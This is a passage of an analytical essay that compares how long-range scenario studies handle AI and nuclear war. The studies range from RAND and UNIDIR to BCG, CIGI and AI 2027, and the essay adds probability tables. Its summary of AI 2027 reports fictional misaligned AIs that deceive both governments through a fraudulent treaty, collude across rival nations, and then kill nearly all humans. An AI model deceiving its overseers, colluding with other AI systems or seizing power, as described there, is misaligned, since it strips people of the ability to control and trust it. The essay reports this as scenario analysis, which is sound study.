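Lang and colleagues reserve AGI for the chapter on shocks, where it leads to the "Singularity", when AI exceeds human reasoning and improves itself rapidly without people. This is close to "AI Abundance", where AI has taken over most professional work and so already nearly meets the usual definition of AGI. They describe the shocks as improbable. Yet in spring 2026, when their study appeared, a panel of AI experts gave forecasts that imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The two judgements don't flatly contradict each other,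 because runaway self-improvement is a more extreme event than AGI, but AGI is likely enough to belong in the main scenarios.

### Early attempts to join the two

One scenario from before the recent boom in AI did combine AI and nuclear war. The National Intelligence Council's previous edition, published in January 2017, includes a fictional memoir by an American national security adviser in which India and Pakistan slide into a crisis. AI systems that support military leaders make the crisis worse by misclassifying attempts to deter as signs of aggression. It ends with the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the shock pushes the great powers to cooperate. Planners rarely use a nuclear attack to drive a story, and it worked here because the attack was small enough for the story to continue.

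In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which looked ahead to 2040. They held workshops with specialists in AI and in nuclear security, who disagreed widely. Some doubted that AI would ever be good enough to matter much, while others worried that an enemy would trick it. Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that helps find and target an enemy's weapons, and AI as a trusted adviser to leaders in a crisis. They concluded that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 even with only modest progress. A state might fear for its ability to retaliate because of what it believed a rival's AI could do, even if the belief was false.

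The point about beliefs still holds, and most specialists still doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. AI advisers came into use much sooner than a 2040 horizon suggested. Military analysts already use chatbots to write intelligence reports, including the false one about the Chinese ship, and nobody had to trick the chatbot in that case either. However, no government says it lets a chatbot advise on launching nuclear weapons.

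Geist and Lohn cautiously assumed that AI would progress modestly, to show that even limited AI could be dangerous. Progress since then has been rapid, and 2040 is still 14 years away. They asked how AI would affect deterrence between governments run by people, but by 2040 the AI's own goals may also matter.

The table compares the five main studies.

| Study | Looks ahead to | AI assumed | Nuclear war |
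|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2018 | 2040 | Modest progress, with AI that tracks weapons and advises leaders | The outcome under study |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | 2040 | Widespread AI but no AGI | Nuclear use possibly more likely, but absent from the scenarios |
| UNIDIR (Grand-Clément) | 2045 | One of several emerging technologies | Absent, though a risk in the most violent projection |
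| BCG (Lang and colleagues) | 2050 | Close to AGI in one scenario, with AGI itself as a shock | Absent from the scenarios and from the list of shocks |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2055 | Growing dependence on AI | A danger in one pathway, but not said to happen |

The American series may have ended with *Global Trends 2040*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced the closure of the group that wrote the reports. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. The British unit survives as part of a group that also designs the armed forces, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures*.

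### Why planners leave nuclear war out

A company that wants to know how to compete in 2050 would learn very little from a scenario in which Russia and the United States destroy each other's cities in 2035. But many nuclear wars would still leave a future to plan for. The smallest war between India and Pakistan modelled in the 2022 famine research kills 27 million people and leaves most of the world's industry standing. Planners can also write about drastic breaks. In the most radical of the five scenarios in *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, a global shock transforms the whole international system.

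Low probability is a better reason for leaving out nuclear war. On the median nuclear expert's figures, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by the end of 2050 is about 6%. If a study has four scenarios and each stands for roughly a quarter of all possible futures, a nuclear catastrophe is too unlikely to need its own scenario. But planners don't apply this rule consistently. Lang and colleagues say they did not choose their scenarios by likelihood, and their list of shocks includes an agreement between nations to stop economic growth, which is probably no likelier than nuclear war.

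BCG's scenarios also exclude "extreme, low-likelihood events that are incompatible with business planning". This makes some sense for companies, since a firm can't do much to prevent a nuclear war and its rivals would suffer too. But some of BCG's general advice, such as buying supplies from several regions, would help a company after a regional nuclear war or the loss of Taiwan's chip plants, so clients could use a scenario about either.

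The excuse is much weaker for governments. The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons and must plan for the possibility that deterrence fails. UNIDIR exists to help countries disarm, and it created its scenarios to identify threats that they could act on. Grand-Clément identifies 18. The closest to nuclear war is that states build up arms to feel safer, and her suggested remedies include more openness about weapons and stronger arms control treaties. These are sensible, but a scenario in which they had failed would have shown more clearly what they are meant to prevent.

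Diplomacy may be part of the explanation. Describing a nuclear war would mean naming the countries that fight it, which a UN institute might find awkward. The UNIDIR team chose not to examine particular countries, and the five stories name none of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Planners could address much of this by giving a rough chance of nuclear war alongside each scenario, without writing a new one. If the annual risk in "Battling Blocs" were 0.5%, double the median expert's estimate, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 would be about 11%. Readers would then know that the scenario describes the other 89% of such worlds.

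### Whether AI breaks the slow trends

Studies that look decades ahead depend on trends that change slowly. The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026) explicitly bases its four scenarios for the world economy in 2040 on the same set of trends, including continued rivalry between the United States and China.

Some of these trends should continue even if AI progresses very rapidly. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2055 has already been born, so most countries will almost certainly have older populations. Carbon dioxide already in the air will keep warming the planet unless somebody removes it. Economic growth is much less certain to follow its current trend, because it depends on how fast people can work and invent, which AI could change.

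BCG's figures show how strongly the past limits what planners are willing to imagine. In the "AI Abundance" scenario, Lang and colleagues assume that AI and robots take over much of human work, yet the world economy grows by only 5% a year from 2025 to 2050. That is barely faster than the 4.8% reached during the post-war boom, the best 25-year period since 1850. The economy in 2050 would be 3.4 times its present size. If growth instead stayed at the recent 3.4% until 2035 and AI then raised it to 10%, the economy would be almost six times its present size by 2050.

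Such growth is possible but far from certain, because AI might spread as slowly as electricity did. AI could be superhuman at research in 2032 and much of the economy could still look familiar in 2040. In that case the slow trends might hold for another decade or more, except where software matters most, such as in cyberwarfare and intelligence analysis, which both affect nuclear risk.

Even without AI, slow trends have been a poor guide to war. When the UK Ministry of Defence published the first edition of Global Strategic Trends in 2003, Russia was a partner of NATO. By the sixth edition, in 2018, many people thought the world economy was too interconnected for states to risk a war. The seventh treats a full-scale conflict with worldwide effects as plausible. Each edition was reasonable when it appeared and took several years to replace, while AI companies now release new models every few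 months.

Fast AI could also make the consistency ratings wrong. Experts judge which projections fit together from how the world has worked so far, and they seem to think conflict and innovation fit badly. In UNIDIR's "War and Peace", rivalry between two blocs leaves too little money for research, and innovation stalls. In "Battling Blocs", most of the ambitious research serves defence, and productivity grows at only half its present rate. Cooperation goes with rapid progress in "AI Abundance" and in UNIDIR's most hopeful scenario.

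But fear of an enemy can speed up research, as the history of the atomic bomb suggests. The most dangerous combination for nuclear risk is rapid AI progress among hostile nuclear powers, and none of these scenarios quite describes it. BCG's "Digital Darwinism" comes nearest. In that scenario, AI is barely regulated, there is an arms race in AI and space technology, and defence spending is 4% of world income. But Lang and colleagues focus mostly on how this affects inequality, and companies in the scenario hold more power than governments.

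A few general studies have started to connect war and AI. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future*, a regular survey of global trends by an international network of futurists, describes the race for AGI as both aiding the nuclear arms race and partly replacing it. The Atlantic Council's summary of what its respondents expected by 2036 lists AI that matches or surpasses people alongside more nuclear-armed states and a war over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war. Zweibelson (2026) goes furthest. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps' university press, he expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt strategic thought completely. If he is right, AI would change how most other trends develop, so planners can't simply add it to a list of them.

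## How scenarios of an AGI future treat nuclear war

Scenarios about AGI are more likely to mention war than general studies of mid-century are, but in some of the best known it never breaks out. The rules of a 2022 contest to imagine the world of 2045 excluded war. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China come close to war, and then their AIs negotiate a peace. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report from the think tank CIGI, warns of war between superintelligent powers but doesn't describe one. These works are useful for understanding how AI might push nuclear powers towards war, but much less useful for understanding what a war would do to AI.

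### The contest that ruled war out

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, offered prizes worth over $100,000 for plausible and attractive visions of 2045. According to its *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. The rules required entrants to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

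In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, said they wanted AI to be the one great change, so they kept everything else close to the present. He gave a nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an example of what this rule excluded. His other reason was that he thought people had already put plenty of effort into imagining dystopias.

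The Future of Life Institute later added to its launch post that the rules were also meant to make entrants work out how the world could avoid wars as AGI arrived. Each entry had to answer that question in fewer than 250 words, and the organisers hoped the answers would suggest policies to campaign for. The contest therefore assumed peace but asked entrants to explain it, while BCG's "Battling Blocs" gives no such explanation.

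Several readers of the launch post thought the rules contradicted each other. They expected superintelligence within a few years of AGI, which would upset any balance of power. One of the people behind the rules replied that the aim was an interesting but "not too interesting" scenario, and that it made sense to vary one thing at a time. The rules don't mention Russia, despite its nuclear arsenal.

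Another reader had a more practical objection. If someone had asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID, people would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better than they turned out to be. Policies based on those stories would have failed, because nobody could choose how infectious the virus was. The reader proposed letting entrants rely on very difficult actions, but not on good luck. By that standard, an entry could avoid war through an inspection treaty that took 15 years to negotiate, but not by assuming that no crisis over Taiwan ever occurred.

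One finalist, commenting on the same post, described an entry in which better tools for governing and making decisions help humanity manage AI wisely. Those tools are a good answer if the danger is that leaders will miss an available deal, but a weaker one if the danger is a commitment problem, which a better understanding of the situation does not remove.

### Where war enters *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario was written one period at a time and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. As early as mid-2026, Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. In February 2027 China steals an OpenBrain model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan.

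By August, AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research, and American defence officials ask whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an enemy blind and defenceless. The White House tells the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort. China is two months behind and wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest. In October a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned, and the story splits according to its decision.

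In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on. The AIs of both countries frighten their own armed forces with reports of the other side's new weapons, including an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. In response, the American AI offers weapons such as a few thousand undersea drones that could follow enemy missile submarines and attack them all at once. Neither side uses its new weapons. In 2029 the AIs propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor will replace them both, and the governments accept. The treaty is a fraud because the successor serves the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines.

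In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a safer one, which uses up its lead. China fears that America's much larger stock of chips will leave it permanently behind, and considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. In February 2028 the safer AI advises the President that racing ahead could lead to war, "including potentially nuclear war", and that a compromise would reduce the danger. The President chooses to race, reasoning that China may not fight and that the two sides could probably make a deal before a war went nuclear.

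That theory deserves more attention than the story gives it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China goes to war, and leaders fail to stop one in five such wars before somebody uses a nuclear weapon. The President is then accepting a 6% chance of nuclear war within months. The median nuclear expert gives a nuclear catastrophe about a 5% chance over two decades. (Not every nuclear war would kill 10 million people, but one between these two countries easily could.)

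The gamble succeeds because the Chinese AI, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray its own government. The two AIs agree on a treaty. To enforce it, each country gradually replaces its chips with ones that can run only an AI bound by the treaty. Once most chips on both sides have been replaced, a government that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war. This addresses the commitment problem because neither side has to trust the other's promises. But in each ending, at least one government is deceived about the treaty, and peace lasts only because it doesn't find out in time.

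Nuclear weapons have oddly little effect on the last part of the slowdown ending. In 2030 a bloodless coup removes China's government, and countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls. The story doesn't explain why leaders in Beijing or Moscow accept this without threatening to use their arsenals. In the race ending, by contrast, the AI moves slowly, according to a note, partly because humans still have nuclear weapons and might stop it.

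AI 2027's summary lists "war, a deal, or effective surrender" as the three ways a race to superintelligence can end. Both of the story's endings contain a deal. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander writes that if America were about to reach superintelligence three months before China, he thinks China might consider something drastic, such as strikes on American data centres. He compares the leading country's temptation with that of the United States during its early nuclear monopoly, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. No branch of the story follows such a war to its end.

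### Wars that start for other reasons

In *AI 2027*, governments consider war mainly because of AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post written during the American war with Iran, starts from ordinary geopolitics. Its author imagines a war over Taiwan joining the wars over Ukraine and Iran. Xi Jinping had told China's army to be able to win a war for Taiwan by 2027, though the author notes that being ready to fight is different from planning to. The author asks whether a Chinese victory, combined with economic warfare, could end America's AI boom while China's industry went on to lead the world by 2030.

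The post's implied criticism of *AI 2027* is only partly fair, since Taiwan appears in the story several times. But the story has no war that starts for reasons unrelated to the AI race and then changes the race. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes this to the method of always picking the most plausible next step, which leaves out interruptions such as a superpower starting a war with its neighbour. Suppose a story covers five years in quarterly steps, with a 3% chance of a major interruption in each quarter. No interruption is the most plausible outcome at every step, yet the chance of at least one over the 20 steps is 46%.

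Readers of the post disagreed about who would gain from a war. One wanted the figures in *AI 2027* reworked for a world in which America had lost its Taiwanese chips and had about as much computing power as China. Neither country's leading AI company could then risk slowing down if its AI turned out to be misaligned, so the safer ending would be much harder to reach. Another reader expected war to hold back both countries, because trade between them would stop and each might attack the other's power grid with cyberweapons or electromagnetic pulses.

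Judging by the story's figures, losing Taiwan would take years to erase the American lead in computing power. In August 2027 American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10%. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to catch up. That fits the post's date of 2030, but in the race ending superintelligence arrives in December 2027. An invasion of Taiwan would take effect too late to stop it, so China would have to destroy data centres on American soil. Faster AI progress therefore makes a war over Taiwan less useful as a way to stop it, and gives a desperate government more reason to consider attacking a nuclear power directly.

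### Scenarios written to test plans

Other organisations have written sets of AI scenarios for governments to check their policies against. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has written five, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI speeds up its own progress and by whether one developer dominates or several compete.

In "Plateau", the slowest of the five, geopolitical tension helps to stall AI without any fighting, by discouraging investors. Defence analysts decide that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. In the worse of its two endings, hackers use freely available AI to compromise thousands of American servers. The United States does billions of dollars of damage by shutting down the infected systems, but doesn't retaliate against another state. This is a reasonable picture of a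 world where AI disappoints, and it shows how much of the nuclear danger in other scenarios comes from the belief that one side is about to gain a decisive advantage.

CIGI's scenarios come from a workshop it held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible worlds for 2030, then developed five of them into scenarios.

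"Precarious Precipice" is the scenario that involves nuclear weapons most directly. In it, AI is powerful but short of AGI. One country might suddenly learn to find and destroy mobile nuclear forces, which would weaken deterrence and make a war between great powers more likely. This scenario is the closest to current debates among nuclear specialists.

In "Hypercompetition", at least two companies or states control superintelligences. In one version, they are the American and Chinese governments. Neither side could be confident of defeating the other without serious damage to itself. That might produce a stable balance, much like nuclear deterrence, and the AIs might even advise their governments that peace was in their interest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the early period, before the balance settles, would be the most dangerous. They also assume that anyone with a superintelligence is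 effectively omnipotent over anyone without one. Russia's roughly 4,000 warheads would then be useless against anyone who had one, which most deterrence specialists would dispute.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's remaining scenario with superintelligence under human control, "Hyperpower", has only one superintelligence. The danger is tyranny, and they suggest that real military force might be the only reliable check on it. They would consider putting the superintelligence under an organisation that included rival military powers, which could threaten to retaliate if one member tried to seize it. Nuclear weapons might then protect people from whoever controlled the AI, although the members would have to believe each other's threats.

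The CIGI report lists a global catastrophe as one thing that could conceivably stop AI progress. But in "AI Stall", the scenario where progress stops, the cause is technical, and the economy grows quickly as businesses adopt existing AI. A stall caused by nuclear war would be very different. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include global conflict among the factors they mostly left out, and they invite readers to add it.

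They also argue that governments should prepare for AGI even if it had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, because so much would be at stake. By the same reasoning, the set of scenarios should include nuclear war. The upper-quartile forecast among nuclear experts implies about a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe in five years, and the median forecast implies a little over 1%.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) presents eight scenarios. A RAND summary reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and US rivals benefit, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

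The first two names are comparisons with periods when nuclear deterrence held. The real Cold War included the Cuban missile crisis, so its peaceful end is a poor guide to how a second one would go. In "The Corked Bottle", a disaster stops AI without destroying the means to build it, because governments draw a lesson from the disaster. A small nuclear war could have the same effect if people blamed AI for starting it.

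| Work | Looks ahead to | AI assumed | Treatment of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute contest | 2045 | AGI for at least five years | Excluded, but entrants must explain how the world avoided it |
| *AI 2027* | 2030, with a glimpse of 2035 | Superintelligence in late 2027 or spring 2028 | Planned for and threatened, then averted by a deal between AIs |
| CFG, "Plateau" | 2029 | Useful AI, but no AGI | Trade war and cyberattacks |
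| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2030 | From a stall to superintelligence | A serious risk in two scenarios, but not followed through |
| Pavel and colleagues, three scenarios | The emergence of AGI | AGI, or a halt before it | Rivalry in one, and a halt caused by an AI malfunction in another |

### Why the order of events matters

The future divides into four branches, depending on whether AGI has arrived by the end of 2045 and whether there has been a nuclear catastrophe by then. If both have happened, the order also matters, so the table splits that branch in two.

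The table uses the median nuclear expert's hazard estimate of 0.25% a year from the end of 2026, and assumes that AI does not change this hazard. It also assumes that a catastrophe before AGI delays AGI by ten years. The first column of figures uses the expert panel's dates for AGI, including its 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The second assumes that AGI will arrive at the end of 2032 unless war delays it.

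| By the end of 2045 | Panel's dates for AGI | AGI at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and no catastrophe | 29.5% | 95.4% |
| AGI, then a catastrophe | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| A catastrophe, then AGI | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| A catastrophe and no AGI | 3.8% | 0% |
| Neither | 65.9% | 0% |

The total chance of a catastrophe is about 4.6% in both columns, but the likely wars differ. If AGI arrives on the panel's dates, about 85% of the risk comes before it, so the main questions are how long a war would delay AGI and who would be left to build it. If AGI arrives in 2032, two-thirds of the risk comes afterwards, in wars between states that may have AGI to plan their attacks and data centres worth attacking.

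The contest's rules allow only part of the top row. They require AGI by 2040, and the panel's dates imply about a 21% chance of that happening with no nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The rules also ban major wars. Excluding futures in which China invades Taiwan by 2030, which the median nuclear expert thought 25% likely, lowers the chance to about 16%, assuming an invasion would not affect when AGI arrived. It makes sense to design a good future for conditions that have a 16% chance of occurring, but the remaining 84% requires other plans.

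Scenarios that assume peace also hide the risks of some policies. Suppose that rushing AI into the armed forces would help a careful developer stay ahead, and so cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. It would also double the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe, adding about 4.4 percentage points of nuclear risk by 2045. The policy might still be worthwhile, since losing control of AI could be much worse than a nuclear war, but in a scenario that excludes war it appears to have no downside.

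### A design, a stress test and a forecast

A hopeful design, such as an entry in a worldbuilding contest, starts from a future people want and looks for a way to reach it. Its author may assume that peace lasted, as long as somebody could take the steps that preserved it. An entry can describe an unlikely future but fails if it depends on luck. The contest's organisers told entrants that worldbuilding "is not prediction".

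A stress test takes a plan and looks for conditions that would make it fail. CFG offers its scenarios as stress tests. The likelihood of the conditions matters less than how badly the plan would fail, so there is less reason to leave nuclear war out of a stress test than out of any other kind of scenario. For example, a European government might plan to run its hospitals on AI in American data centres. A scenario in which a war cut the connection to those data centres would test the plan better than one in which the price of AI rose.

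A forecaster has to say how likely each outcome is, so that others can check the forecasts later. Kokotajlo and colleagues give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, which makes *AI 2027* closer to a forecast than to either of the other two. But even the most likely single story is usually improbable. If a story has 20 turning points and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. They could be similarly clear about war by publishing the chance that China attacks Taiwan or American data centres in each ending.

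AI 2027 also invited readers to write alternative branches, with prizes planned for the best. One could begin in February 2028, when the President decides to race and China has already made vague threats. In this branch, China blockades Taiwan, the United States sends ships, and missiles hit a data centre in Texas. The writer would have to decide whether the President treats that as an attack on a company or on the country, and whether OpenBrain's AI is still running when the President asks it for advice.
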